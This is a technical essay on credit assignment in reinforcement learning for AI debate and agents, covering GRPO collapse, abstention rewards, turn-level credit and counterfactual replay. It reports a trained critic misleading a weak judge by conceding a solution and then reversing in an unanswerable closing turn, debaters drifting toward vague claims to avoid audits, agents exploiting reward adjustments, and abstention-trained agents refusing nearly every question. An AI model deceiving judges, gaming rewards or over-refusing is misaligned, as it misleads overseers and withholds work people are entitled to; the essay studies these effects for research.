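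In one run, the probability of correct responses began to fall well before the reward did. It was flat at first, then fell steadily between steps 60 and 120 while the reward kept rising. After step 120 the probability dropped sharply and the updates became so large that a single one lowered the probability of the correct responses on more than half of the sampled questions. The model's growing uncertainty made later penalties more damaging, which Deng and colleagues call a death spiral.

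They trace part of this to good searches inside failed answers. By step 140, about 60% of wrong answers began with a query that found the same documents as a correct answer had. GRPO penalized those queries along with the mistakes that followed, and the probability of first queries fell faster than that of second ones. Wu and colleagues found something similar in a different training set-up. They estimated that about 44% of the intermediate steps GRPO penalized in a 7-billion-parameter model were probably correct, counting a step as correct if every document it retrieved also appeared in a successful attempt. Human reviewers judged 89% of a sample of such steps helpful, so the estimate is rough but reasonable. Mistaken penalties were more common in early turns.

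Deng and colleagues added a rule that counteracts falls in probability for responses with zero or positive advantages. It acts only when the total probability of a turn drops, and only on the tokens responsible. Ordinary GRPO collapsed within 300 steps on all four models they tried, and the rule prevented every collapse. On their 7-billion-parameter base model, training with the rule produced exactly correct answers 48.0% of the time, compared with 35.0% for the best published result that ordinary GRPO reached before collapsing.

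The method did less well when Wu and colleagues tested it. It avoided collapse on two models but failed to train a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, although Deng and colleagues had reported good results with models of that family and size. Wu and colleagues think the rule restricts exploration too much. They attribute collapse to negative advantages outweighing positive ones, which pushes the model away from fluent text whenever that text ends in a wrong answer. In their experiments, rebalancing positive and negative advantages for the final answer removed the remaining nonsense.

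An audited debater faces rarer but far larger penalties than a search agent does. Whether Alice's training would collapse in the same way depends heavily on clipping, the baseline and the size of each update.

### Exposure

A style can also become rarer because it actually fails more audits. Suppose 2% of Alice's claims are false in any style, and she makes ten claims in a detailed argument and two in a brief one. The chance of at least one false claim is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%, for the detailed argument and 1 − 0.98², or 4.0%, for the brief one. The table assumes that audits catch every false claim and that penalties average 1, as in Alice's debate.

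| Style | Claims | Debates with a false claim | Average cost, one penalty per debate | Average cost, one penalty per false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 10 | 18.3% | 0.183 | 0.20 |
| Brief | 2 | 4.0% | 0.040 | 0.04 |

With a penalty for each false claim, the detailed style is still 0.16 worse off, even if the auditor finds every flaw and training penalizes only the flawed tokens. This gap is slightly larger than the 0.143 under one penalty per debate because a detailed argument with two false claims now receives two penalties. To offset it, the extra detail would have to win Alice more than one additional vote out of eight from the judge.

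The judge in a debate depends on specific claims that Bob can attack, though a developer might accept briefer arguments because they contain fewer falsehoods. Bob has less to attack in "the function handles unusual inputs sensibly" than in a statement about what happens to an empty list. If auditors penalize only definite falsehoods, debaters are least likely to be penalized for vague claims.

The developer could reward Alice for true claims. If a false claim carries a penalty of 1 and her error rate is 2%, a credit of 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204, for each true claim makes the expected score per claim zero, so the number of claims no longer matters. But the credit encourages padding, as summed step scores do. A hundred trivial truths would earn 2.04, enough to offset two false claims. The credit also balances the penalty at only one error rate. A hard but useful claim with a 10% chance of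 being false would lower her expected score by 0.08, so she still has reason to stick to easy ones. Dividing the penalty by the number of claims also encourages padding, because each extra claim reduces the penalty for a false one.

### Misplaced blame and wrong rewards

The three routes need different remedies. Chance and shared representations can misplace blame, so that training makes a style rarer even though it earns as much reward as the alternatives. More audits, a better baseline or more precise credit assignment may help. With exposure, the reward itself is wrong, because a style that the developer wants earns less. Better credit assignment then makes training follow the wrong reward more closely, and only a change to the reward will help.

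A developer can often tell whether a style deserves the blame by freezing the model, sampling many debates and comparing the average reward, including audit penalties, of debates with and without the style. If debates with the style earn as much but the style is becoming rarer in training, the blame is misplaced. This comparison can mislead when the style leads to the mistake. Alice's walk-through leaves her without a ready answer to Bob, and it earns less on average only because she then makes a false claim. Correcting that habit would be better than rewarding walk-throughs.

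#### Bob's concessions

In Google DeepMind's debate experiment, Kenton and colleagues report that Bob, the critic, conceded often early in training but rarely late in training, a change that could look like misplaced blame. Under the default instructions, Bob was supposed to confirm correct solutions, and misleading the judge counted as a direct failure of the role. Alice's accuracy improved during training, so an honest critic should have conceded more often over time.

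The reward explains the change without any misplaced blame. Bob is rewarded only for votes against Alice, so he gets almost nothing for conceding to a correct solution, but objecting to the wording of the problem occasionally earned part of the reward. Conceding is also a bad choice when Alice is wrong, so a critic that maximizes this reward has no reason to concede.

Other details of the experiment support this reading. Each question trained only one turn, so Bob's reward did not spread to other turns. Bob also behaved the same way under a different prompt that asked for the strongest evidence against Alice. When the team rewarded Bob in a separate experiment for correctly judging a frozen model's solutions, Bob learned to do so reasonably well. This suggests that Bob was able to judge solutions but stopped conceding because conceding was not rewarded.

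The evidence for the change itself is qualitative, as the team gives no counts of concessions and describes its analysis as partly automated. Misplaced blame within a single critique could also have sped up the change, because every token in a critique still shared one reward. It is also unclear how to reward concessions. Preliminary runs that allowed a draw did no better than training without Bob, and sometimes did worse.

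#### Abstaining

The clearest measurements of a style disappearing come from tests of whether models say they don't know. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on answerable mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earned 0. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions. On one set of word problems, a 7-billion-parameter model refused to answer 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards, and the other models showed similar declines.

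This training sometimes rewards a guess but never a refusal, so a decline in refusals is expected. Song and colleagues confirmed this by replacing 10% of the training questions with unanswerable ones, for which only a refusal earned a reward, while keeping the same method of credit assignment. The same model then refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems. On a test of factual questions, which were absent from training, refusals rose from 9% to 99%. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 90% to 85%. One smaller model hardly improved until unanswerable questions made up 30% of training.

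Rewarding abstention can make agents refuse too often. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained search agents with GRPO and rewarded refusals with just 0.05. Agents trained from scratch refused 99.9% of the time. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may have contributed, since a single refusal that earns 0.05 among seven failed attempts gets the maximum advantage of +2.65.

More careful settings trade some accuracy for fewer wrong answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain and found a larger loss. One 3-billion-parameter model answered 22.7% of answerable questions correctly, down from 49.1% for its starting model,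 although it was about as accurate as before on the questions it attempted. The training had mostly taught it to attempt fewer questions. A debater that faces heavy penalties for false claims could likewise make fewer claims without getting better at telling which ones are true.

#### Long derivations

The evidence on long derivations is weaker. Deng and colleagues trained the DeepSeek model in their mathematics work with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, and its responses became progressively shorter. They attribute this to the limit, but lacked the computing power to test a larger one. A derivation that was cut off before its answer probably received no reward, however sound its steps were. Length would then have the same effect as the number of claims has in an audit.

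Some developers shorten derivations on purpose. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) penalizes correct responses that are longer than the shortest correct one in their group, but only on tokens where the model was uncertain. Wrong responses keep the ordinary GRPO advantage on every token, so the method does not protect a long derivation that contains one mistake.

#### Repeated searching

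The best evidence that misplaced blame can suppress a useful way of working comes from search agents. Wu and colleagues reduced the penalty on each intermediate step in proportion to the share of its documents that successful attempts had also retrieved, but left the reward for the final answer unchanged. The agents made more valid searches, and their average score rose from 52.6 to 56.3. Changing only how credit was assigned would have been less likely to help if the reward itself had favoured fewer searches.

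Wu and colleagues' complete method scored 56.7, but halving the penalty on every intermediate step scored 55.1, so much of the benefit may come from milder penalties rather than from identifying the correct steps. Their adjustment also favours queries that find useful documents, which makes it partly a new reward and further weakens the case. They had to block the adjustment for repeated queries so that agents could not exploit it.

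## Rewarding or penalising each turn separately

A developer can apply a penalty to one side of the debate, to one of that side's turns, or to some of the tokens in that turn. Researchers who train debaters already give the two sides separate credit. The two narrower options come from work on agents that use tools or revise their own answers, and nobody appears to have tried them on debate.

### One side at a time

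In the Alice and Bob example, the developer chooses to apply the penalty of 50 only to Alice. Debate rewards usually add up to a fixed total, and a developer who kept to that rule would give Bob 50 whenever an audit caught Alice. Training would then reinforce anything Bob writes that tends to draw false claims out of Alice, whether or not he exposes them.

The two sides also need separate baselines. In 2026, Wells and co-authors trained debaters with role-grouped advantages. They ran eight debates on each question, then subtracted the eight debaters' average reward from each debater's reward and the eight critics' average reward from each critic's. They justify this grouping as a way to reduce variance and say that small tests seemed to favour it.

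Audits make separate baselines more important. Suppose four of eight debates on Alice's question contain the false claim, and an audit catches one. Alice's rewards then average −5.6 and Bob's average 0.375. With separate baselines, Bob's advantage is +0.125 in the honest debates and −0.125 in the others. A single baseline for all 16 rewards would be their average, −2.6, and Bob's advantages would become about +3.1 and +2.9. Training would then strongly reinforce everything Bob wrote in all eight debates because Alice failed an audit in one of them. Most of this added reinforcement is noise that averages out over many groups, but it is more than twenty times the size of Bob's advantages under separate baselines.

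Separate baselines only partly protect Bob. When one model plays both sides, as in this experiment, a penalty on Alice's tokens also changes how the model writes as Bob.

### A critic that reversed itself

Wells and co-authors used the harder questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote a solution as the debater and attacked it as the critic. A weaker 8-billion-parameter Llama model judged. In the longer version of the game, the debater rebutted the attack and the critic replied last. For comparison, they also trained the debater without a critic, rewarding it in one run for convincing the judge and in another for correct answers.

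With the weak judge, the debate runs' accuracy fell between those two. With the Qwen model as the judge, the runs hardly differed, and that model could already tell correct solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly when training began. Each result comes from a single run, and the team put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the version without a critic.

The critic learned to mislead the judge. In the longer game with the weak judge, verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 updates, mainly because the judge rejected more correct solutions. In the transcripts, the critic attacked solutions in harsh, emotive language whether or not they were right. It learned to agree in its first turn that a solution appeared correct, then call the same solution incorrect in its closing turn. Despite this, the debater's accuracy kept rising.

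Both of the critic's turns received the same credit. In an invented debate over a correct solution, the critic's share of the judge's votes is 2/8 before it speaks, 1/8 after it agrees with the solution, 1/8 after the rebuttal, and 7/8 after its closing attack. If critics earn 0.5 on average on this question, each turn gets an advantage of +0.375, and training reinforces the true concession as much as the false attack. If an audit catches the false attack, a transcript-level penalty also falls on both turns, so the critic learns to concede less often.

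Rewarding each turn separately could distinguish the true concession from the closing attack. If each turn's reward equals the change in the critic's votes, the concession earns −0.125 and the closing attack earns +0.75. An auditor who names the faulty turn could also confine the penalty to the closing attack.

Without the audit, however, the critic would still benefit from the attack because the judge believed it. Rewarding each turn based on the judge's votes would only concentrate the credit on the false statement. It might also undervalue the concession, which could have helped the critic by making the debater's rebuttal less careful or the later reversal more convincing.

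Wells and co-authors trace the behaviour to the rules of the game. The critic gains only by persuading the judge that the solution is wrong, and nobody can answer its last turn. They suggest either a large penalty when the debater can show that a critique is spurious, or closing statements that both sides write at the same time. They have not yet shown that either change works.

### Combining a turn's reward with the outcome

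Methods that reward turns have to decide how much credit an early turn gets for what happens later. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents*, propose multi-turn GRPO, which mixes the two kinds of reward. At each turn before the last, it samples several versions of the turn from the same point in the conversation. The turn's own advantage, I, is the usual GRPO advantage computed from that turn's rewards, and the outcome advantage, O, is the same quantity computed from the final rewards. Turn k of K then receives

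I_k + α × I_(k+1) + … + α^(K−k) × O

where α is between 0 and 1, and every token in the turn gets the same total. Suppose α is 0.5 and the developer counts the audit penalty in the reward for Alice's second turn, which is turn 3 of the debate. Turn 3 receives the penalty in full, turn 1 receives half of it and turn 5 none. GRPO's limit of −2.65 for a group of eight still applies to each turn's own advantage.

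Wei and colleagues tested multi-turn GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model that answered trivia questions in two turns, first searching and then answering. The fairest comparison is with GRPO trained on the same turn and outcome rewards, added into one total for the whole transcript. That version matched the correct answer exactly on 33.5% of questions, compared with 50.1% for multi-turn GRPO. GRPO with only the outcome reward scored 0%, while the instruction-tuned model without this training scored 15.6%.

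The number of transcripts the method needs grows exponentially with the number of turns. With eight versions of each turn, it needs 64 transcripts per question for three turns and 32,768 for six. Every transcript must also have the same number of turns, which is awkward for search agents but normal in a debate.

Some methods, such as *MTDrive* (2026), a training method for self-driving models, give each turn credit only for its own reward. Wei and colleagues tested a related approach, in which they cut each search transcript into single turns and trained on every turn as a separate example. The models often earned high turn rewards but gave poor final answers. With turn rewards, this approach averaged 29.3% over seven sets of questions, compared with 44.7% for PPO trained on whole transcripts and 32.0% for the instruction-tuned model without this training. Cutting up the transcripts was itself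 harmful, since the same approach with only outcome rewards averaged just 33.5%.

On whole transcripts, turn rewards helped PPO much less than they helped GRPO. PPO already scored 43.2% with the outcome reward alone, so adding a turn-by-turn assessment from a 120-billion-parameter model raised its score by only 1.5 points.

### Extra rewards and the best policy

An extra reward for one turn can change which behaviour earns the most overall. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Give every state s, here the transcript so far, a number Φ(s), called its potential. For each move from a state s to the next state s′, add the reward

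F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on later rewards, equal to 1 if a reward counts the same whenever it arrives. This is potential-based shaping. Any policy that is best with the extra rewards is also best without them. The theorem also has a converse. For any extra reward that depends only on the move and does not have this form, there is some task in which adding it makes the best policy worse than the original one.

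The proof is short when γ is 1. Over three moves, the extra rewards are

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate potentials cancel, so if the final state has a potential of zero, the extra rewards always total −Φ(s₀), however the model behaves. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single moves can still earn positive extra rewards, even within a loop, but no policy can raise its total extra reward by looping.

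The theorem can be used to move a penalty to an earlier turn. If the state includes the auditor's finding, the potential can be set to −50 from the moment the false claim appears in a transcript that will fail its audit, then returned to zero at the end. Alice then loses 50 in turn 3 and gets 50 back at the end, which cancels the penalty she would have received there. Her total is unchanged, so her best policy is too.

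An arbitrary penalty on one turn is not returned later. Suppose a developer distrusts claims that the judge cannot check and subtracts 0.2 from any turn that contains one. Alice has two honest replies to Bob. A detailed reply that correctly describes the surrounding program earns 0.50, and a vaguer one earns 0.375. The judge cannot check the description, so the penalty lowers the detailed reply to 0.30 and makes the vaguer one the better choice. A potential-based penalty would return the 0.2 at the end, so the detailed reply would still earn more.

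The audit penalty is meant to change the best policy. Under the theorem, a developer can change when the penalty arrives without changing how strongly it deters.

Moving the penalty to turn 3 keeps it off turn 1 only if each turn is credited with only its own reward. The penalty then applies to 400 tokens, and the false claim makes up 7.5% of them. But turn 1 also receives no penalty for leading Alice into the claim, and the variance of the penalty is still 49.

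### A turn's score and its credit

A turn's score does not necessarily measure what the turn contributed. *TCPO* (Liao, Chen and Tang, 2026) studies models that revise an answer several times while an automatic checker scores each attempt. A turn can score well just by repeating an answer that an earlier turn corrected, or score badly but make a later success possible.

Suppose a model's three attempts score 0.4, 0.2 and 0.9. The table shows several ways of turning those scores into credit.

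| Measure | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Change from the previous score | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.7 |
| Improvement on the best earlier score | +0.4 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Hindsight credit | none | +0.3 | none |

TCPO first rewards each turn for its improvement on the best earlier score. After the first success, it also gives a small reward to turns that keep the answer right and penalises turns that make it wrong. Before the first success, turns that bring no improvement get hindsight credit, which is the best score the model reached later minus the average for comparable attempts. The example assumes this average is 0.6, so turn 2 gets 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

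Hindsight credit can reward a useless turn when a later one happens to make up for it. TCPO therefore also samples alternatives to some turns from the same point and compares their scores with the original's. It does this only for the turns whose text the model gave the lowest probability, which it treats as a sign that their credit is uncertain.

Liao and colleagues added these parts one at a time while training an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The figures are the share of problems for which at least one of eight attempts reached a correct answer at any turn.

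| Basis of each turn's credit | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| One reward for the transcript | 56.6% | 27.9% |
| The turn's score | 59.0% | 30.3% |
| Change from the previous score | 59.8% | 30.4% |
| Comparison with the best earlier score | 62.2% | 31.5% |
| The same, with hindsight credit | 63.4% | 31.7% |
| The same, with sampled alternatives | 65.2% | 32.2% |

On the mathematics test, using turn scores produced 2.4 of the 8.6 points gained, and converting the scores into credit produced the rest. The last two steps added six and nine problems out of 500, so those gains may be partly due to chance. On the programming test, using turn scores produced more than half of the gain.

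TCPO also changes what training rewards, because the improvements add up to the best score the model reached at any point. This suits a model that can stop as soon as the checker accepts its answer, but a debate judge decides at the end. A debater whose strong opening failed under questioning would keep the credit for it unless the penalty for spoiling a success was larger.

### Dividing a turn's credit among its tokens

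Three methods from 2026 go one stage further by fixing a turn's average credit and then dividing it unevenly among the tokens. Two of them use almost the same formula. These are VETTA, which Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, describe, and the method that Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose. Token j of turn k receives

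A_k + β × (a_kj − the average of a over the turn)

Here A_k is the turn's credit, a_kj is a separate estimate for the token, and β sets how much the tokens may differ. Subtracting the average lets the token estimates move credit around within the turn without changing the turn's average.

Both kinds of estimate come from a value network, which PPO uses to predict the final reward. A turn's credit is the change in that prediction between the start of the turn and the start of the next, plus a fraction of the next turn's credit. Ren and colleagues set this fraction to 80%, so in Alice's debate a change in the prediction during turn 5 would count in full for turn 5, at 80% for turn 3 and at 64% for turn 1. Within a turn, they use a separate rate of 95% per token. With only that per-token rate, the signal would almost vanish within one 400-token turn.

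The third method, FACTOR (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *How Much, Then Where*), multiplies the turn's credit by a weight for each token. The weights are never negative and average one, so a token in a penalised turn can receive more or less of the penalty but never a reward. To set the weights, a frozen copy of the model rereads the text with the environment's response in view. In a penalised turn, tokens that look less likely in hindsight receive more of the penalty. For Alice, that response could be the auditor's report that empty lists do reach the function.

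Because the average is fixed, reducing the penalty on some tokens increases it on others. Suppose turn 3 has a credit of −49.4 and its 30 false tokens get a weight of 10 each. Those tokens receive −494 each, and the other 370 receive about −13 each. FACTOR's settings were milder. Every token kept at least 45% of the turn's credit (−22 in this example), and the weights became equal again after 50 of the 150 training updates.

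The next table compares each method with a version that gives all tokens in a turn the same credit. Ma and colleagues used a model with 7 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues 1.5 billion, and Ren and colleagues 4 billion, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Test | Equal credit within a turn | Credit divided among tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTOR | ALFWorld, simulated household tasks | 92.2% | 92.0% |
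| FACTOR | WebShop, a simulated online shop | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| FACTOR | ScienceWorld, simulated science tasks | 46.8% | 48.9% |
| VETTA | WebShop | 68.0% | 72.8% |
| Multiscale optimization | BrowseComp-Plus, hard search questions | 41.8% | 48.1% |
| Multiscale optimization | GAIA, questions for general assistants | 34.2% | 39.5% |
| Multiscale optimization | Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 7.9% | 9.9% |

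Dividing credit among tokens helped on every test except ALFWorld. The FACTOR results are averages over three training runs. Ren and colleagues ran each setting once and reported the best saved version of each model, so their larger gains are less certain. The table's equal-credit result for VETTA is the better of two runs, and the other reached only 59.8%.

Subtracting the average mattered a great deal in VETTA. Adding the token estimates to the turn's credit without centring them scored 55.0%, worse than using either estimate alone with the value network trained the same way.

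Giving each turn the right credit seems to matter more than dividing that credit among its tokens. When Ma and colleagues replaced FACTOR's separate credit for each action with one value for the whole transcript, success fell by 2.5 points on average over their three tests. Removing the division among tokens lowered it by 1.2 points. Ren and colleagues found that about 90% of the variation in their value network's predictions within a transcript was between turns, which suggests the turn is a sensible unit for credit.

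A developer would have to adapt FACTOR before using it on debaters. It refines credit only for the text that the environment executes, such as a search or a click, while the model's reasoning still receives the advantage of the whole transcript. The developer could treat a debater's visible argument as the action. But if the debater planned the false claim in private, the reasoning that led to it would receive the same advantage as the rest of its reasoning.

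### When an opponent replies

Unlike a simulated shop, Bob is trying to make the agent fail, which changes how to measure a turn. Suppose Alice has seven of eight votes after turn 1, three after Bob's objection and four after her honest reply in turn 3. If seven votes count as a success, TCPO's rule would penalize turn 3 because the count fell from seven to four, even though Bob caused the fall and Alice's reply won back a vote.

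Comparing the votes just before and just after each of Alice's turns fixes that error but creates an incentive to cheat. Alice could open weakly, let Bob take four votes, and earn a reward of 0.5 for winning them back, with no net gain in votes. The potentials no longer cancel because the sum leaves out the votes that changed during Bob's turns.

It is better to measure the change from the start of one of Alice's turns to the start of her next, so that it includes Bob's reply. The turn credits in VETTA and multiscale optimization already work this way, with the environment's response in place of Bob's. Suppose the false claim raises Alice from three votes to six, and Bob's answer cuts her to two. Her credit is then −1/8, whereas scoring straight after her turn would give +3/8. The extra rewards add up to the same total whatever Bob writes, so they do not change Alice's best response to any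 fixed strategy of Bob's, or Bob's best response to any fixed strategy of Alice's.

The measure has a gap at the closing turn. Nobody answers that turn, so its credit depends only on the judge's reaction. In the experiment by Wells and co-authors, the critic reversed itself in the closing turn.

Bob also keeps learning, so the same honest reply may win fewer votes later in training as he gets better at attacking it. A value network trained on earlier debates will then overestimate the reply's value. Comparing debates from the same update is safer because Alice faces the same version of Bob in all of them. Bob's replies still vary between those debates, so a single debate is weak evidence of how good a turn was. A developer could replay the debate several times from the same turn to average out that variation.

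A larger difference is where the scores come from. Liao and colleagues used test suites and known answers, which a wrong solution cannot pass by being persuasive. For most turns, a debate has only the judge's votes. If Bob cannot refute the claim about the surrounding program, Alice's false turn keeps its positive credit in the 49 debates out of 50 that nobody audits.

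## Replaying the debate from each turn to find which one mattered

A developer can measure what a turn contributed by keeping the transcript fixed up to that turn, having the model write several versions of the turn, and running the debate from each version to its end. If some versions consistently lead to higher rewards, the turn must be the reason, because everything before it was identical. This method, which researchers call counterfactual replay, needs only the final reward of each debate, so nobody has to score the turn itself.

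### Comparing versions of one turn

Let h be the transcript before the turn and a one version of the turn. The advantage of that version is

A(h, a) = E[R | h, a] − E[R | h]

Here E[R | h, a] is the average reward of debates that begin with h and continue with a, and E[R | h] is the average over all the versions the model might write. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, estimate this quantity for teams of models that pass messages to one another. Their method, C3, samples n versions of a message, plays version j to the end one or more times and takes the average reward, Q_j. The advantage of version j is then

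A_j = Q_j − average of the other n − 1 values of Q

Leaving Q_j out of its own baseline keeps the estimate unbiased. GRPO includes Q_j in the group average, which shrinks every advantage to 7/8 of its leave-one-out value in a group of eight.

Suppose the developer replays Alice's debate eight times from each of her three turns and audits every resulting debate. The developer also cuts the penalty from 50 to 1, so that the average penalty stays the same. A debate with the false claim then earns 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, and an honest one earns 0.50.

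| Replayed turn | What happens in the eight debates | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About half go on to contain the false claim, whatever turn 1 says | 0 |
| 3 | Some versions contain the claim and others don't | −0.375 with the claim, +0.375 without |
| 5 | All eight contain the claim, because turn 3 is part of the fixed text | 0 |

A transcript-level penalty would have applied equally to all three turns. Replay scores each turn, whereas a decisive-error search looks for the earliest step whose correction would have changed the outcome.

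Replay can still assign blame to an early turn for leading to the mistake, because it measures how much a turn changes the reward, not whether the turn's claims are true. In the earlier variation, where the false claim follows 60% of Alice's walk-throughs and 10% of her lists of inputs, replaying turn 1 gives the walk-through an advantage of −0.075 and the list +0.30.

*RTPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) splits the advantage of a whole transcript into three parts, as seen from one turn. An audited debate that opens with the walk-through and contains the false claim has an advantage of −49.375. Seen from turn 3, its parts are as follows.

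| Part | Size |
|---|---|
| Effect of the text before turn 3 | −0.075 |
| Effect of turn 3 itself | −0.30 |
| Chance events after turn 3 | −49.00 |

Replay removes the first part, because all the versions share the text before turn 3. The third part comes from whether a version happens to be audited. Replay can only average that out over many versions, unless the developer audits all of them.

### Google DeepMind's rule

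Kenton and colleagues trained their debaters with a form of replay that they call prefix-then-diverge. For each training question, it works as follows.

1. The training program picks one turn of the debate at random, with equal odds. In the variant with a rebuttal, there are three to choose from.
2. The current model writes each of the turns before it once. This text becomes the fixed prefix.
3. At the chosen turn, the model writes several independent responses.
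4. The model continues the debate from each response to its end, writing each later turn once, and the judge votes on every finished debate.
5. The program computes the policy gradient from the responses at the chosen turn only.

When the program picks Alice's rebuttal, her opening is only context, so training neither rewards nor penalizes it. When it picks her opening, only the opening gets credit, but a persuasive false rebuttal can still inflate that credit. Some of the inflation is noise that averages out over many questions, but the rule will reinforce any kind of opening that regularly sets up such a rebuttal.

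The rule also doesn't change how blame is assigned within a turn. If the program picks turn 3 of Alice's debate, all 400 tokens of a version with the false claim get the same advantage, even though 370 of them contain no error. The debaters also reason privately before each response, and those reasoning tokens probably get the same advantage too.

Training one turn per question is slow. In the two-turn debates, only about half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. Kenton and colleagues give this as one reason debate took more updates to reach its best accuracy, along with a learning rate they cut to a quarter for stability. They did not compare the rule with training on whole transcripts, so it is unknown how much the rule contributed to the success of their debates.

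### Replay inside a single answer

Assigning blame within a turn requires replaying from points inside it. Kazemnejad and colleagues did this for single answers to math problems with VinePPO, which keeps PPO's training procedure but replaces its value network with replays. They divide an answer into reasoning steps, and the model writes nine continuations from the start of each step. The share that reach the correct answer estimates the value of that point. A step's advantage is the value at its end minus the value at its start, and every token in the step receives that advantage. For example, if three of nine continuations succeed from the start of a step and eight of nine succeed from its end, the step's advantage is 5/9, or about +0.56. If the next step leaves the count at eight, its advantage is zero.

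VinePPO trains on the original answer and uses the continuations only for measurement, while prefix-then-diverge trains on the alternatives. VinePPO's gradient estimate is unbiased even with one continuation per point, and adding more only reduces the noise.

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested VinePPO on models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters, using school and competition mathematics. Every method trained on 64 answers per question, not counting VinePPO's extra continuations. VinePPO scored highest with both models on both sets of problems, ahead of PPO and GRPO. Each VinePPO update took up to twice as long as a PPO update on the larger model and up to five times as long on the smaller one. But VinePPO needed far fewer updates, so it matched PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time on the larger model and about a third of the time on the smaller one. Raising the number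 of continuations from one to three to nine improved the smaller model's accuracy and shortened training overall.

VinePPO also compares its estimates with a reference built from 256 continuations from each point. Throughout training, its estimates fell within 0.05 of the reference between 70% and 90% of the time. PPO's value network started well below that and reached 65%. The network's errors grew towards the end of an answer, where the text was less like its training data. VinePPO's errors shrank there because the model's continuations became more predictable.

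A developer could replay Alice's turn 3 from each of its steps in the same way, but the audit penalty makes the estimates much noisier. With a reward of 0 or 1, the average of nine continuations has a standard error of at most 0.17. If the nine continuations follow the false claim and the developer audits each with probability 1/50 and a penalty of 50, the standard error is about 2.3. That is about three times the 0.75 by which the claim lowers Alice's reward on average.

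### Replay across several turns

Replays that share their early text form a tree. RTPO, the method of Li and colleagues, first plays one complete conversation as the trunk. It then returns to the last turn, samples alternatives there, plays them to the end and updates the model. It repeats this one turn earlier each time, using the updated model to finish the conversation. An early turn therefore gets credit according to how well the improved model can follow it up.

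In their cleanest comparison, Li and colleagues gave every method the full conversation as input, so the methods differed mainly in how they assigned credit. Averaged over four mathematics tests, RTPO solved 79.1% of problems, while three other methods that assign credit to turns or branches solved between 74.7% and 78.2%. RTPO scored below the best of them on one test, 66.7% to 73.3%. Two of the tests have only 30 problems each, so one problem on either test changes the average by 0.8 points, about the size of RTPO's lead over the runner-up. RTPO had a larger lead over plain GRPO, 61.7% to 53.7% on a wider set of tests, but those two methods also differed in the text given to the models and the timing of updates.

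The evidence from Chen and colleagues is stronger. In their team, one model writes a plan and another writes the solution. Using four continuations per version, C3 ranked alternative plans with a correlation of 0.69 to a reference made from 16 continuations. Two such references correlate at only 0.73, so there was little room to do better. A value network trained on the same data reached 0.29. Averaged over five runs, the team solved 8.3 percentage points more of 500 competition problems when trained with C3 than when trained with a multi-agent version of GRPO. However, the two models cooperate, and neither gains from a mistake.

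*AT²PO* (2026), another tree method for agents, reports a conflicting result. Of the several ways it tried to turn branch outcomes into credit, giving each turn the average outcome of the branches below it worked best. Subtracting the value of the previous turn, or of the starting point, gave noticeably worse results. Both values are estimates from a few branches, so the subtraction may add more noise than it removes.

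### When a replay identifies a cause

A replay shows what a turn caused only if every version of the turn starts from the same situation. Zhang uses the term "effective state" for everything that affects the rest of the conversation. According to Zhang, if two versions of a turn start from the same effective state and have the same later players, judge and sources of chance, the average difference in their rewards is an unbiased estimate of the turn's effect.

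The second result concerns a developer who has only the text of past conversations. In Zhang's example, a hidden coin flip decides which of two actions a model takes, and the reward is always 1. In a debate, the hidden factor could be a conclusion Alice reaches in private. Depending on that conclusion, she gives Bob either a detailed reply or a vague one, each half of the time, and she always wins. Two explanations fit this record equally well.

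| | Detailed reply in every debate | Vague reply in every debate | Effect of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | Always wins | Wins only where Alice chose it | +1/2 |
| Second explanation | Wins only where Alice chose it | Always wins | −1/2 |

Training should encourage detail under the first explanation and discourage it under the second. The text, replies and rewards are the same in both cases, so collecting more transcripts cannot show which explanation is correct. Zhang therefore treats the effect as unidentifiable when state is missing.

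Debates in the DeepMind set-up can be replayed even though the debaters' reasoning is hidden. Each debater's prompt contains only the question and the visible transcript, so private reasoning from one turn does not carry over to the next. Replaying a turn therefore only requires restoring the visible text from before it, and the model reasons afresh for each version it writes.

A debater that kept private notes between turns would be harder to replay. Bob might notice a weakness while writing turn 2 and save it for turn 4. If the developer restores only the visible text, Bob loses that note, and Alice's next turn looks safer than it was. Chen and colleagues sort such cases by how the system handles the missing information. If the developer records and restores the notes, the replay is valid. If a component is truly random, the developer can draw it again from the same distribution, which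 adds noise. Chen and colleagues offer no guarantee when the developer can do neither. Replaying from the middle of Alice's turn also requires restoring her private reasoning for that turn before the visible sentences it led to.

Even the complete text of a debate does not restore a model's exact internal state. Zhang cites evidence that feeding the same text back in can add noise to credit estimates, and recommends repeating identical branches to measure how much they differ.

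### Bob's part in the answer

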